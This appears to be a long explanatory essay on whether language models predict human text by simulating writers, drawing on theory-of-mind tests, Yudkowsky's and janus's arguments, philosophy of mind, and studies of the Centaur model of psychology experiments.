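Most tests use post-trained models, so their results may not come from predicting text. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, tested two families of open models at different points in training, using the wine story and others like it. Some versions ended with "David thinks the wine is in the" and others with "David goes to get the wine from the", which doesn't mention a belief.

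At the end of the main pretraining stage, only OLMo 2 7B and 13B did better than chance when the character had a false belief, and only when the text included "thinks". Without that word, they did worse than chance. A model would make errors of this kind if it simply chose the place where the wine used to be after "thinks", and the place where it is now otherwise.

| Where David was | Ending | Right answer | Shortcut's answer |
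| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Away | "thinks" | Garage | Garage |
| Away | "goes to get" | Garage | Fridge |
| Watching | "thinks" | Fridge | Garage |
| Watching | "goes to get" | Fridge | Fridge |

The shortcut is right half the time. The base version of OLMo 2 13B was among the models that scored 74.5 per cent in Trott's experiment, so it must also use information about what David saw. But it made mistakes that a reliable record of beliefs would prevent. Its most likely completion of "Marta thinks the wine is in the" was "garage", although Marta had moved the wine to the fridge herself. The model could identify where the wine had been and who moved it to the fridge, but not who had put it in the garage.

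Pretraining teaches base models something about beliefs, but it takes a lot of text. According to *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026), OLMo 2 first did better than chance on false beliefs after about an eighth of its training data. The Pythia models, trained on about a tenth as much data as OLMo 2, stayed at chance whatever their size. Larger OLMo 2 models also tended to do better on false beliefs and worse on true ones, which again suggests that they partly rely on the shortcut.

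Post-training then made OLMo 2 13B much better at predicting where David would go when he was misinformed and the sentence didn't mention what he thought. Some such improvements may come from using an ability the base model already has. Steele and colleagues asked models what one character thinks another character believes. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B was right 9 per cent of the time and the post-trained version 94 per cent. But when the prompt guided the base model through the two steps, its accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent.

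The gap matters most for the strongest results, which come from post-trained models. GPT-5 is post-trained and generates reasoning before it answers, so we can't tell from its scores what its base version would predict as the next word. Steele's work makes it likely that parts of the mechanism form in pretraining, but Prakash and colleagues traced the full sequence of lookbacks only in post-trained models.

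### A record of who saw what

The mechanism these researchers describe is a mental-state model by the definition used here. It represents what each character believes about each object, based on what that character could see, and changing that representation changes the prediction. This goes further than estimating fixed traits such as age or chess rating.

None of the steps that Prakash and colleagues found in the model corresponds to a step in David's thinking, so the model isn't simulating him step by step. David remembers putting the wine in the garage, wants to serve it and walks there. He doesn't look himself up as the first character in a story or choose between his belief and the facts, because to him the garage is where the wine is. The model also keeps the fridge available in case a later sentence needs it, much as Maia-2 keeps track of threats that a beginner would overlook.

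Models use similar labels to keep track of ordinary objects and their properties, and Prakash and colleagues present their work as an extension of that research. A sceptic could therefore call this bookkeeping, but a record of beliefs doesn't need its own machinery, as long as the entries depend on what each person knows. A better objection is that the stories are too simple. They leave out most of what makes people hard to predict, such as mixed motives or a belief that someone would rather not admit. A model can handle the wine example by looking up an entry, but predicting the text of a novel may take much more than that.

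### Whether people do it the same way

People may also solve the task by consulting a record. Someone who reads about the wine probably doesn't relive David's shopping trip, but we would still say she understands what he believes. If people do this too, it seems unfair to count the lookup against the model. Some theories describe people in similar terms. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) represents a person's understanding of other minds as a small programming language with a "thinks" construct. Without that construct, the language can't represent false beliefs and may describe a three-year-old better. The paper shows that such an account can be precise, but it doesn't show that the account is true of people.

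The patterns of error give mixed evidence. In Trott's experiment, people were also more likely to choose the out-of-date place after "thinks" than when the sentence didn't mention a belief, and the size of this effect was near the middle of the models' range. Trott and colleagues suggest that writers often use "thinks" when the belief is doubtful or false, and that people and models could both learn this association from language. But whether the character had seen the move affected people's answers more than any model's. The model that best matched people's answers explained only 26 per cent of the variation between versions of the stories. GPT-5 differs from people in the other direction, because it lacks their bias towards what they know to be true.

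Similar errors wouldn't prove that people and models use the same method, and their errors could differ even with a shared method if one of them applied it less reliably. Philosophers also disagree about how people understand one another. But if people do use a record of who saw what, that would be a good reason to credit models with some of the understanding that human readers have. It would also mean that people can predict where David will go without re-enacting his thoughts. In this case, the comparison with human readers would count against the third step of the argument about writers' minds, that simulation is the best way to predict people.

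## An actress who predicts drunks, and whether a predictor must think as the writer does

A reader who expects David to look in the garage usually knows more about the wine than David does. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the 2023 essay cited at the start, Eliezer Yudkowsky builds a general argument on gaps like this between producing words and predicting them. (GPT is the name of OpenAI's series of language models, but the argument covers any model that predicts text.)

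He concludes that greater ability still improves prediction after a predictor has become as capable as the people who wrote the text. He also concludes that a predictor of human text probably doesn't think as people do. Someone could accept the first conclusion and still believe that the best way to predict writers is to simulate them.

### Text that is easier to write than to predict

Yudkowsky imagines a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. The writer picks 89 and 97, multiplies them and writes "8633, 89, 97". A reader who has reached 8633 has to factor it to know what comes next. If the primes have hundreds of digits, the writer still does one multiplication, but nobody knows how to factor the product on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time.

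He makes the same point with hashes. A hash function scrambles a text into a code of fixed length, and a good one is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose a page gives the code first and then the password behind it, which is 20 random lower-case letters. A predictor that can't reverse the hash has a loss of 94 bits on the password. Given the code, the password's entropy is close to zero, because hardly any other password would produce the same code. The entropy floor doesn't account for how much computing a prediction takes, so the formula for expected loss counts nearly all of the 94 bits as the model's own error, even though no model anyone could build would avoid it.

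Ordinary writing contains milder cases. A scientist copying a measurement into a results section, or a reporter writing down who won an election, only has to look at the result. Someone predicting those words has to predict how the experiment or the vote turned out.

Yudkowsky also distinguishes making human errors from predicting them. A teacher who knows how pupils go wrong in subtraction can predict their mistakes without making them.

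| How the pupil subtracts | 52 − 38 | 61 − 27 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correctly | 14 | 34 |
| Takes the smaller digit from the larger in each column | 26 | 46 |
| Borrows ten but forgets to reduce the next column | 24 | 44 |

A pupil who answered 26 to the first problem will probably answer 46 to the second. The teacher can predict this by running the pupil's faulty procedure in her head. But she also has to know the other procedures and work out which one this pupil uses, which she would do badly if her own arithmetic were faulty.

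In the last example, somebody asked to make up random words says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo." Yudkowsky imagines a mind that hears the first three words, perhaps after reading everything the speaker has posted online, and gives "mongo" a probability of 20 per cent. He says no GPT was at this level. The mind's loss on the word would be 2.3 bits, compared with 16.6 for a predictor choosing among 100,000 equally likely inventions. The predictor has to find the one word the speaker said, even though anything the speaker said would have been human speech. But if the choice came down to chance in the speaker's brain, it is part of the entropy, and no mind could predict the word as well as Yudkowsky describes.

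These examples answer the claim that a model can't become more capable than people because it learns only from what people wrote. They don't show that training will produce such a model, or that prediction rewards every kind of ability. A commenter called titotal pointed out that a model trained only on human chess games would learn to predict how a player like Magnus Carlsen moves, and that Stockfish, which is built to win, would easily beat it. Another commenter, Tom Shlomi, replied that texts often state an outcome before the events that led to it. If the game records named the winner first, a prompt announcing a win for White might lead the model to play better than any human. That is speculative, since people won all the games the model would have learned from. The chess models that outplayed the players they learned from did so by averaging out individual blunders, and the effect disappeared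 when those players were stronger.

### People against small models

Researchers can test part of the claim about ability by giving people the task a language model is trained on. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, paid 60 people to guess web text one token at a time. As in Shannon's game, the players saw the right answer after each guess. They made 18,530 guesses, with an average accuracy of 29 per cent. GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, got 56 per cent on the same text. GPT-Neo-125M, a model about 1,400 times smaller, did better than every player. Practice didn't help much. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took roughly five hours, scored between 26 and 32 per cent.

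People aren't used to reading in tokens, which explains some of the gap. The gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, but this also removed many rare names, whose frequencies a model is likely to know better than a person does.

Accuracy is also a different measure from loss, which depends on the probability given to the right token. Nobody can state a probability for each of 50,000 tokens, so Shlegeris and colleagues ran a second game. They showed 54 people a passage with two possible next tokens, the real one and one that a small model had generated, and asked how likely each was compared with the other. These ratios are enough in principle. If h(x) is the probability that a person gives to token x, and y is the token that came next, then

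h(y) = 1 / Σₓ [h(x) / h(y)]

where the sum runs over every token, including y. For example, if only two other tokens were possible and they seemed half and a quarter as likely as y, then h(y) would be 1/(1 + 1/2 + 1/4), or 57 per cent. The researchers estimated the sum from a small sample of likely tokens.

By this measure, people did worse than GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters. The comparison is rough because it treats all the players as if they had the same probabilities, and some of them found the scoring hard to understand. The scoring also penalizes overconfidence heavily, so the result partly reflects poor calibration rather than poor knowledge of language. However, the method tends to underestimate losses.

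The result supports Yudkowsky's claim that being human isn't enough to predict text well, but it is weak evidence about ability in general, because the players could all write more coherently than GPT-Neo-125M. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a coherent writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor needs a probability for every plausible one. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay gave the example of a sentence that begins "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of". People would test whether a model knows the country, but the loss gives equal weight to predicting "capital" after "the".

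The players in the experiment, being human, could imagine what the writer was thinking, yet they did worse than networks that were surely too small to simulate anybody. At that level of loss, knowing a great deal about words helped more than resembling the writer did. Larger models may already have made most of the gains available from knowing about words, in which case modelling the writer would help them more.

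### The actress

In the 2023 essay, Yudkowsky compares a good predictor to an actress who plays somebody by guessing which mistakes that person would make. Guessing correctly doesn't mean she is just as prone to mistakes. He and Nate Soares developed the comparison in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. There, an excellent actress learns to predict every drunk in one bar as an individual rather than a stock character. They argue that neither learning to do this nor acting out her predictions would make her drunk.

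Training adjusts a network whenever that improves its predictions, so they imagine someone adjusting the actress's brain in the same way. An adjustment that made her drunk would also make her thoughts sloppy, and she might forget whether she was predicting Alice or Carol. Her predictions would get worse, and whoever was adjusting her brain would learn to avoid that change. Similarly, a language model has to predict many accounts of psychedelic trips. If its own processing became disordered in the way the writers' thoughts were, it might predict that an English speaker would continue in Chinese.

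This is a good argument that the predictor as a whole won't come to resemble each person it predicts. It is weaker against the third step of the argument about writers' minds, because a sober predictor could still run a drunk's thinking in some contained part of itself. The teacher does something like this when she works through a subtraction using her pupil's faulty method. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this possibility, and say only that such a simulation doesn't usually "leak out" and turn the predictor into the thing it predicts.

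*If Anyone Builds It* gives a separate reason to doubt that a language model would use this method. People can predict how Alice will act in anger by letting part of themselves be angry and seeing what they would do. This works because people share the same basic brain structure, so each can use their own brain as a template for another's. A language model starts training with nothing in common with the writers and has to learn about anger from scratch. *If Anyone Builds It* also notes that good reasoning under uncertainty usually keeps several possibilities open rather than simulating one in detail, as the ideal reader of the encyclopedia does when it weighs the three types of author.

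The argument from templates is strongest at the start of training. Later, a network may have learned to add, plan a route or spot a contradiction, and it could reuse those abilities to predict people who do the same things. Learning one general human procedure and adjusting it for each writer might also take less space than storing separate facts about everyone. In his 2023 essay, Yudkowsky replies that nobody predicts how a flint will break by learning to be flint in general and then deciding which flint to be. This reply is weaker for arithmetic, because the predictor may need to do the same sum as the writer.

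Brain recordings provide some evidence that language models and people process language in similar ways. Schrimpf and colleagues reported in 2021 that the better a language model predicted the next word, the better its activations could predict people's brain activity as they took in sentences. Antonello and Huth have since argued that this may be because prediction teaches a network features of language useful for almost any purpose, not because the brain works by predicting words. In either case, the recordings come from people who were reading or listening, so they don't show that a model reproduces what a writer thinks while deciding what to say.

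### What a simulator simulates

The broad definition of a simulator given at the start comes from janus's essay *Simulators*, the best-known account of language models as simulators. Astral Codex Ten dates the essay to September 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, and explains that janus rejects older categories of AI such as the agent, which pursues a goal. Calling a GPT an agent whose goal is to complete text is rather like calling physics an agent whose goal is to make things happen according to physical law.

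In janus's comparison, the model corresponds to the laws of physics, and the characters in the text are "simulacra", which come and go while the rule that produces them stays the same. A character's wrong answer doesn't prove that the model lacks the right one, just as a student's failed exam doesn't reveal a gap in the laws of physics. A different prompt might produce a character who knows the answer.

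janus's simulator simulates how text unfolds. A program that simulates the planets keeps their positions and speeds and calculates where they go next. A language model that generates text keeps the words so far, along with activations that it can recompute from them. It has no record of the writer's brain to update. janus accepts that a page or two of text leaves most of the real situation open, and suggests that a model can fill in details only as the text needs them. For example, a model can leave open whether the diarist had a headache at dinner until somebody mentions an aspirin. This account is compatible with all four grades of modelling the writer, including plain word statistics.

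Much of the disagreement with Yudkowsky is therefore about words. He ends *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* by saying that GPTs are predictors rather than imitators or simulators, and janus replied in the comments that a predictor is a simulator once a program keeps sampling from it. A later reviewer complained that the essay's title is about what GPTs are, while its text establishes only that their training task is prediction. The reviewer also considered the question of little practical importance by 2024, because developers were no longer training models on human text alone. That is a reasonable point about AI assistants, but it doesn't affect what pretraining produces.

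They also disagree about whether there is a performer behind the characters. The actress has a mind of her own, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe a chatbot's manner as a mask over something unknown that isn't very human. janus sees no need to suppose a performer, just as a storm needs none. The chess evidence partly supports each side. When Maia-2 predicts a beginner's blunder, it still detects the threat that the beginner probably missed, much as the actress stays sober while playing a drunk. But a network can hold information that its character lacks without having aims of its own.

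### Two replies from 2023

The best objections to Yudkowsky came from two AI safety researchers, Jan Kulveit and Paul Christiano, in the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. Both agreed that learning from human text doesn't limit a model to human ability.

Kulveit objected to the claim, which Yudkowsky had called "naked mathematical truth", that the task of GPTs is harder than being a human. Part of what a brain does is to predict what the senses will report, and that task has no upper limit either. Kulveit mentions a friend who analysed particle collisions for the discovery of the Higgs boson, and whose brain had to predict the output of an enormously complicated machine. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a similar comparison, using someone who meets a tiger and predicts its pounce by knowing things about tigers. (That example is also a point in Yudkowsky's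 favour, since the person predicts the tiger without thinking like one.)

Yudkowsky replied to Kulveit that he had meant only that being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task. Kulveit then called the comparison of difficulty a "type error", because a task is easy or hard only relative to a standard of performance. People and GPT-4 each do their own task better than the other does, so neither task is simply harder. Yudkowsky's narrower claim is still true, and it is enough for his conclusion about ability. It doesn't support his conclusion about method, which depends on the two tasks being different, not on which is harder, as the later reviewer also noted.

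Kulveit himself thinks the answer depends on how a system uses its limited resources. He divides a person's errors into systematic and random ones. The simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to emulate the process that caused it, as the teacher does with the subtraction. Predicting a random error is more like predicting lottery numbers, so there is little point in trying. On this view, a predictor may think like the writer about some things and very differently about others, so the third step could be right for only some sentences.

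Christiano expects a nearly perfect predictor to think very differently from people, but he doubts that this tells us much about models that are far from perfect. He compares prediction to rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Playing perfectly requires breaking the encryption, which may be harder than proving a famous theorem, but a program can win a third of its games without doing anything difficult.

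Christiano asks instead whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would say, or by predicting what a person would say. One could test this by having the model predict how a news story turns out, first directly and then by predicting the words of someone reasoning step by step about the story. If the second method gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from copying steps that people have written down. Those steps would be spread over many tokens of text, so the network wouldn't have to run them internally to produce a single word. He thinks "figure out who to simulate, then simulate them" is probably a bad description of what happens inside a GPT, even if much of its ability comes from copying human thought.

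### How people predict one another

Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about whether people predict one another by simulation. According to theory-theory, people rely on mostly unspoken generalizations, for example that someone who wants something and believes it is in the garage will tend to go there. According to simulation theory, which Robert Gordon and Jane Heal proposed independently in 1986, people use their own minds instead. In the detailed account that Alvin Goldman developed, you pretend to have the other person's beliefs and wishes, let your own decision-making run on them without acting on the result, and expect the other person to do whatever you decide.

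Goldman supported this with an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky about two travellers who reach the airport half an hour late for different flights. One learns that his flight left on time, and the other that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. Nearly everyone says the second man will be more upset. Goldman doubted that people know a psychological law about near misses, and thought they imagine themselves in each man's place.

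Stich and Nichols, who defended theory-theory, answered with a case where people predict badly. In the 1970s Ellen Langer sold lottery tickets to office workers and later offered to buy them back. Workers who had chosen their own tickets asked for more than four times as much, on average, as those who had been handed one. Stich and Nichols argued that people who hear about the experiment don't expect this result, but should expect it if they predict by running the same decision-making process as the office workers. A defender of simulation can reply that imagining the situation leaves out whatever influenced the people in it. Many philosophers now think that people use both methods, and Goldman's later work combined them.

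Goldman also distinguished theory-driven from process-driven simulation, which helps with the third step. A meteorologist's computer does the first kind when it simulates a storm by applying a theory of the weather, and nothing in the machine resembles wind. In process-driven simulation, the predictor runs a process that is relevantly similar to the one it predicts. Step-by-step simulation of the writer, as defined here, would have to be process-driven. A model that generates a diary from what it has learned about how diaries tend to go on would be a simulator in janus's sense, but it would be closer to the meteorologist's computer.

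Heal's version gives the third step its best support. A person's conclusion depends on the subject matter as well as on their psychology, so predicting it often requires thinking about the subject matter too. If an expense report lists six amounts followed by "the total is", the way to predict the next number is to add them up. The predictor has to reason its way to the same answer as the accountant, but it may add in a different way, in which case its steps wouldn't match hers. If the accountant is tired and makes random slips, using her method does little to help predict her total.

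Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people predict one another by simulation, but argue that this doesn't carry over to language models. If theory-theory is even partly right, they have conceded more than they needed to, because people predict one another partly from general knowledge even though their own brains could serve as templates. A language model without such a template would have even less reason to simulate anyone.

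### The good regulator theorem

One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay cited a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby as a reason to think that detailed prediction requires something close to simulation. Their paper is titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", but the theorem is much narrower than the title.

Their regulator responds to the state of a system, S, with an action, R, and the two together determine an outcome, Z. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means that it minimizes the entropy H(Z). Suppose that in some state of the system it chooses at random between two actions with different outcomes. Always choosing the action whose outcome is already more common overall would lower the entropy, so the best regulator never mixes outcomes in this way. If two actions lead to the same outcome, the simplest regulator sticks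 to one of them. The simplest of the best regulators is therefore a fixed rule

R = h(S)

that assigns one action to each state. Conant and Ashby call this rule a model of the system.

By that definition, a thermostat with a list of heater settings for different outdoor temperatures contains a model of the weather. The list can give the same setting for many temperatures, and nothing in it has to behave like weather. For a language model, R would be its probabilities and S the writer's state. But the model receives only the text, not the writer's state, and every language model's probabilities are already a fixed function of the text. So the theorem doesn't establish that a predictor represents the writer's mind, let alone simulates it.

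John Wentworth proposed a stronger version in 2021. His regulator observes evidence about the system and must store information before it is given one of many possible tasks. If the tasks are varied enough, the best regulator must store the probability of each state of the system given the evidence. This is closer to reading a diary, where a page may matter to many later sentences that nobody can foresee. The theorem supports tracking what the writer believes and wants, as far as these affect the later text. But a list of probabilities satisfies this theorem too, much like the belief states that small networks form when they predict simple sources, so it gives no reason to simulate the writer's thinking.

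### A fixed number of steps for each token

Yudkowsky notes that people may spend hours or days crafting a text, while GPT-4 has to predict each token in about 200 serial steps, "or however many layers it's got". He uses this to show how much ability is useful for prediction, but it is also evidence about whether the model has to think as the writer did.

A transformer processes text in layers, each working on the results of the one below. Llama-3-70B, the main model in the research on lookbacks, has 80 layers. A longer text gives the network more to process in parallel, but each prediction still passes through only 80 layers in sequence. An hour of drafting involves far more sequential steps. Nerve cells take a few milliseconds to respond, so at five milliseconds a step, an hour has room for 720,000 steps in a row. Even at one thought per second, a writer would have 3,600 thoughts in that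 hour.

If the sentence depends on that whole chain of thoughts, the network can't reproduce the chain one step at a time, but it may still predict the sentence in some other way. It can do several things at once that a person does in sequence, and remember results that the writer had to work out. It can also use the words the writer has already written. Halfway through a poem, for example, the text already shows the subject and the rhyme scheme, so the network doesn't need to repeat the hour the poet spent choosing them.

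When a model generates text, the chain can grow much longer. Each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can write down a result and start another 80 layers of computation from it. This is one reason models often solve problems better when they write out the intermediate steps. During pretraining, though, the model reads what people wrote and never continues from its own output. If the writer left out the intermediate steps, the model has to make its prediction in a single pass.

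The limit on serial steps is therefore a strong argument that a predictor does not re-enact long, unwritten thought within one prediction. It still allows short simulations, since subtracting two-digit numbers, even wrongly, takes only a few steps.

### If a person were simulated in detail

The amount of detail could matter morally. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses "mind crime", in which a very powerful AI simulates people to predict their reactions, in enough detail that the simulations are conscious and can suffer. The AI might run enormous numbers of them and delete each one after use. A label such as "fussy eater" can't be harmed, and neither, on most views, can a record that David thinks the wine is in the garage. A process that reproduced a person's thoughts and feelings step by step might be different, particularly if what makes something a mind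 is how it works rather than what it is made of. Philosophers don't agree on how much detail would be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a model doesn't become angry by predicting anger, but their argument is about the actress and doesn't settle whether the character she plays could suffer.

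## Predicting what people choose in psychology experiments

Psychology experiments are a good way to test whether a program that predicts people accurately must also work as they do, because psychologists record what each participant saw and chose and have spent decades developing theories of how people make these choices. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues rewrote the records of 160 experiments as text, covering 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices. They trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B further on this text and called the result Centaur.

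A record looks something like this invented example, which stops just before a choice:

> You can play slot machine F or slot machine J. You press F and win 2 points. You press J and win 9 points. You press

The training loss counted only the participants' responses. Llama's original parameters stayed fixed, and the new parameters added 0.15 per cent to their number. The model was still being trained to predict what people do, unlike in the post-training that produces assistants, so the result is relevant to whether predicting human text requires modelling the writer's mind.

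### How well Centaur predicts

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest. They also tested it on experiments absent from the training data. One replaced a familiar story about spaceships with one about magic carpets. Another had three options, while the most similar game in the training data had two. A third used logic questions based on a law school admission test, although the training data contained no logical reasoning. The table gives the average loss in nats per response.

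| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialized cognitive model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

A cognitive model here is a formula for one kind of task, such as a rule for how much a player's opinion of a slot machine changes after each win. On new participants, Centaur had a lower loss than these models in every experiment compared except one, by an average of 0.13 nats. This improvement is fairly modest. It is about the difference between giving every choice that people made a probability of 64 per cent (a loss of about 0.44) and giving it 57 per cent (about 0.56).

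The comparison also favoured Centaur. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that psychologists usually fit a cognitive model to each participant, whereas Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to everybody. The formula therefore used the same learning rate for fast and slow learners. Centaur could detect the difference from a player's earlier choices, so some of its advantage may come from inferring what kind of player it was predicting. In the game with three options, the formula used parameters from a game with two and did only slightly better than guessing (1.10).

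In another test, Centaur predicted people's moves in four economic games with 64 per cent accuracy, but an artificial player's moves with only 35 per cent. People are also better at predicting other people than artificial players. This is consistent with Centaur using a human-like process, but a program trained only on human choices might predict artificial ones poorly whatever its method.

### Taking the task away

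Several critics suspected that Centaur relied mostly on patterns in people's earlier choices. Xie and Zhu (2025) found in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that Centaur could beat the cognitive models even when they gave it no task, and that it underperformed in other tasks when they removed the earlier choices.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the text of the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. In one of these, participants learn which trees to plant in two gardens, judging by how leafy and branchy each tree is. In the first version, Liu and Ding removed the instructions and kept the record of what happened. In the second, they replaced the instructions with an order to always output J. (*Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, on the news site Live Science, gives this order as "Please choose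 option A".) In the third, they removed everything except the choices.

Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or replaced, and on two when it was given only the choices. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

Centaur did not always output J when the prompt ordered it to, but this is weaker evidence that it fails to follow instructions than it seems. Its task was to predict a person whose earlier choices were in the text, and that person hadn't always pressed J. Anyone predicting the next choice would soon notice that the player was ignoring the order, and would stop relying on it. The result would show a failure to follow instructions only if Centaur had been playing the game itself.

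The version with only the choices is a better test for a shortcut. If a player repeats the previous choice four times in five, a predictor that uses only this habit, and no information about the game, has an average loss of 0.50 nats on a choice between two options, compared with 0.69 for guessing. When Centaur beats a cognitive model on this version, it shows that the order of people's choices contains information the cognitive model doesn't use. But Centaur did significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered versions, so it must use more than earlier choices. Liu and Ding suggest that the original text may also have helped by resembling the training data.

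The Centaur team had not answered Live Science's questions about these findings when the site published its article. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told the site that the work had shifted the burden of proof but hadn't refuted the wider project, partly because it covered only four tasks. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), the Centaur team again tested whether the model generalizes. On tasks outside its training data, Centaur again predicted people better than ordinary language models did, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. Memorized details of particular experiments can't explain that result, although a general habit such as expecting people to repeat themselves might explain part of it.

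### Which parts of the text matter

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested the shortcut explanation more widely. They trained fourteen smaller models on Centaur's data and used eight of them to measure how much predictive information survived as they removed parts of the text from 27 experiments. If a participant has k options, guessing has a loss of ln k, and the share of information retained is

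R = (ln k − loss on altered text) / (ln k − loss on original text)

For example, if there are two options and removing the instructions raises the loss from 0.44 to 0.48, the model keeps 84 per cent of its improvement over guessing.

| What the models received | Information retained |
| --- | --- |
| The original text | 100% |
| No instructions | 84% |
| Placeholders, such as "a shape" or "some points", for what participants saw and won | −12% |
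| Past choices and a minimal description of the options | −26% |

A negative figure means the model did worse than guessing. Removing the instructions made its predictions only slightly worse, as Liu and Ding had found, but removing what the participants saw and won made them much worse. Xie and Zhu's result held on the two tasks of this kind that they had examined, but not on average.

This is good evidence that these models use the content of the experiments. It doesn't measure how much the past choices alone could reveal, because the altered text was unlike anything in training and may have confused the models. A model that recognized the problem could have guessed and retained zero. The models also weren't Centaur itself, although Oh and Gobet trained them in much the same way.

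A second test changed only the order of earlier trials. In one experiment, participants repeatedly chose the odd one out of three objects. The trials were independent of one another, and shuffling the earlier ones made almost no difference to the models' predictions. In another experiment, each offer of money now or later depended on the participant's previous answer, and shuffling did affect the predictions. The models had apparently learned to use the order of choices only when it was relevant.

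Model size mattered little on familiar experiments. With enough trainable parameters added, a 0.6-billion-parameter model predicted new participants' choices as well as Oh and Gobet's reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur. Larger models did clearly better on eighteen unfamiliar experiments. Predicting choices in a familiar experiment therefore doesn't seem to require whatever simulation of people a large network might add.

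### One choice at a time or a whole game

Imagine a 100-turn slot-machine game in which machine A pays more often for the first 50 turns and machine B pays more often after that. A player chooses A until turn 54 and then switches to B for the rest of the game. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the player's 99 choices after the first, missing only the switch. But if the rule is used to play the game itself, it stays on its first machine for all 100 turns, regardless of which machine pays more often.

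Namazova and colleagues used a similar rule to show why predicting the next choice differs from behaving like a person. They then had Centaur play the changing slot-machine game, adding its own choices to the text. It adapted only weakly after the change, and in some runs it chose the same machine throughout. Llama predicted the next choice less well but adapted better when it played alone. (The choices to be predicted in this game came from a standard learning formula, so the comparison wasn't directly with people.)

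A likely reason for Centaur's trouble is that, when it plays alone, it has no real player's choices to correct its predictions. If it happens to make the same choice several times in a row, the text looks like the record of somebody who always repeats, so it predicts more repetition.

In a second game, players sometimes had one free choice and sometimes six. People explore more when they have six, because they have time to use what they learn. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur's play didn't show this pattern. Binz and colleagues had simulated the same game and reported human-like exploration, with an average reward of 54.1 points compared with 52.8 for people. They compared the rewards and a parameter for exploration, while Namazova and colleagues looked at how often Centaur picked the better machine as the game went on, which can differ even when total rewards are similar.

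Centaur's simulations may be more useful where these problems don't arise. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) used them to develop theories about how people weigh several features of two options, and found that the theories could apply to people too. Its appendix notes that the task was close to Centaur's training data, gave no feedback and had independent trials. A mistake on one trial therefore didn't affect the next.

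### The same predictions from a simple rule

A case study in Binz and colleagues' 2025 paper shows how two different predictors can predict the same choices. Participants saw two products, each rated positively or negatively by four experts, some more reliable than others. Suppose only the most reliable expert likes product A, while the two least reliable like product B. Someone who counts positive ratings prefers B, but someone who trusts the most reliable expert prefers A.

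Binz and colleagues used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the participants' choices. Its proposed explanation was that people count the ratings and use the best expert only to break ties. This rule always predicts B in the example, but people sometimes chose A in cases like this, as Centaur predicted. The researchers therefore replaced the rule with a weighted average of the two strategies. The first rule scored 181.7, the weighted average 71.7 and Centaur 72.5 on a measure that penalizes poor fit and extra parameters, so lower is better.

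So a formula with a few parameters predicted these choices as well as a network with 70 billion. We can't tell from the choices whether either of them works the way the participants did. More generally, *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects to treating accurate imitation as a sign of shared mechanisms, and Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, argue that successful prediction doesn't imply successful explanation. Binz agreed in The New York Times (2025) that Centaur doesn't yet point to a new theory of the mind. He hopes it can serve as a benchmark for new theories, which is how the case study used it.

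Bowers and colleagues also argue that Centaur lacks basic human limits. In their tests, its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. People can usually repeat only about seven digits after hearing them once, whereas a transformer has access to every token in its context. It could learn to predict that people forget a long list while having the whole list available.

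### Reading times

Response times can reveal something about how people think. According to Hick's law, people respond more slowly when they have more uncertainty to resolve. Binz and colleagues tested this on nearly four million response times. A statistical model based on Centaur's uncertainty accounted for 87 per cent of the variation, compared with 75 per cent using Llama's uncertainty and 77 per cent using that of the cognitive models. Some of the variation is between participants, which this kind of statistical model can estimate separately, so the gaps between the percentages are more informative than the percentages themselves.

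Reading times provide a similar test for ordinary text. People slow down at words that are hard to predict, and a language model's loss on each word, which psycholinguists call surprisal, predicts some of the slowing. Among early models, those that predicted text better also fitted reading times better. In 2023 Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler found the opposite trend in three families of models, where the larger versions predicted text better but reading times worse. The larger versions especially underestimated how long people spend on names.

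Suppose an article mentions a little-known chemist. A small model might give her surname a probability of 1/1000, a surprisal of about 10 bits, while a large model trained on text containing the name might give it 1/4, or 2 bits. A reader who has never heard of her slows down at the name, and the small model's surprisal matches that slowdown better.

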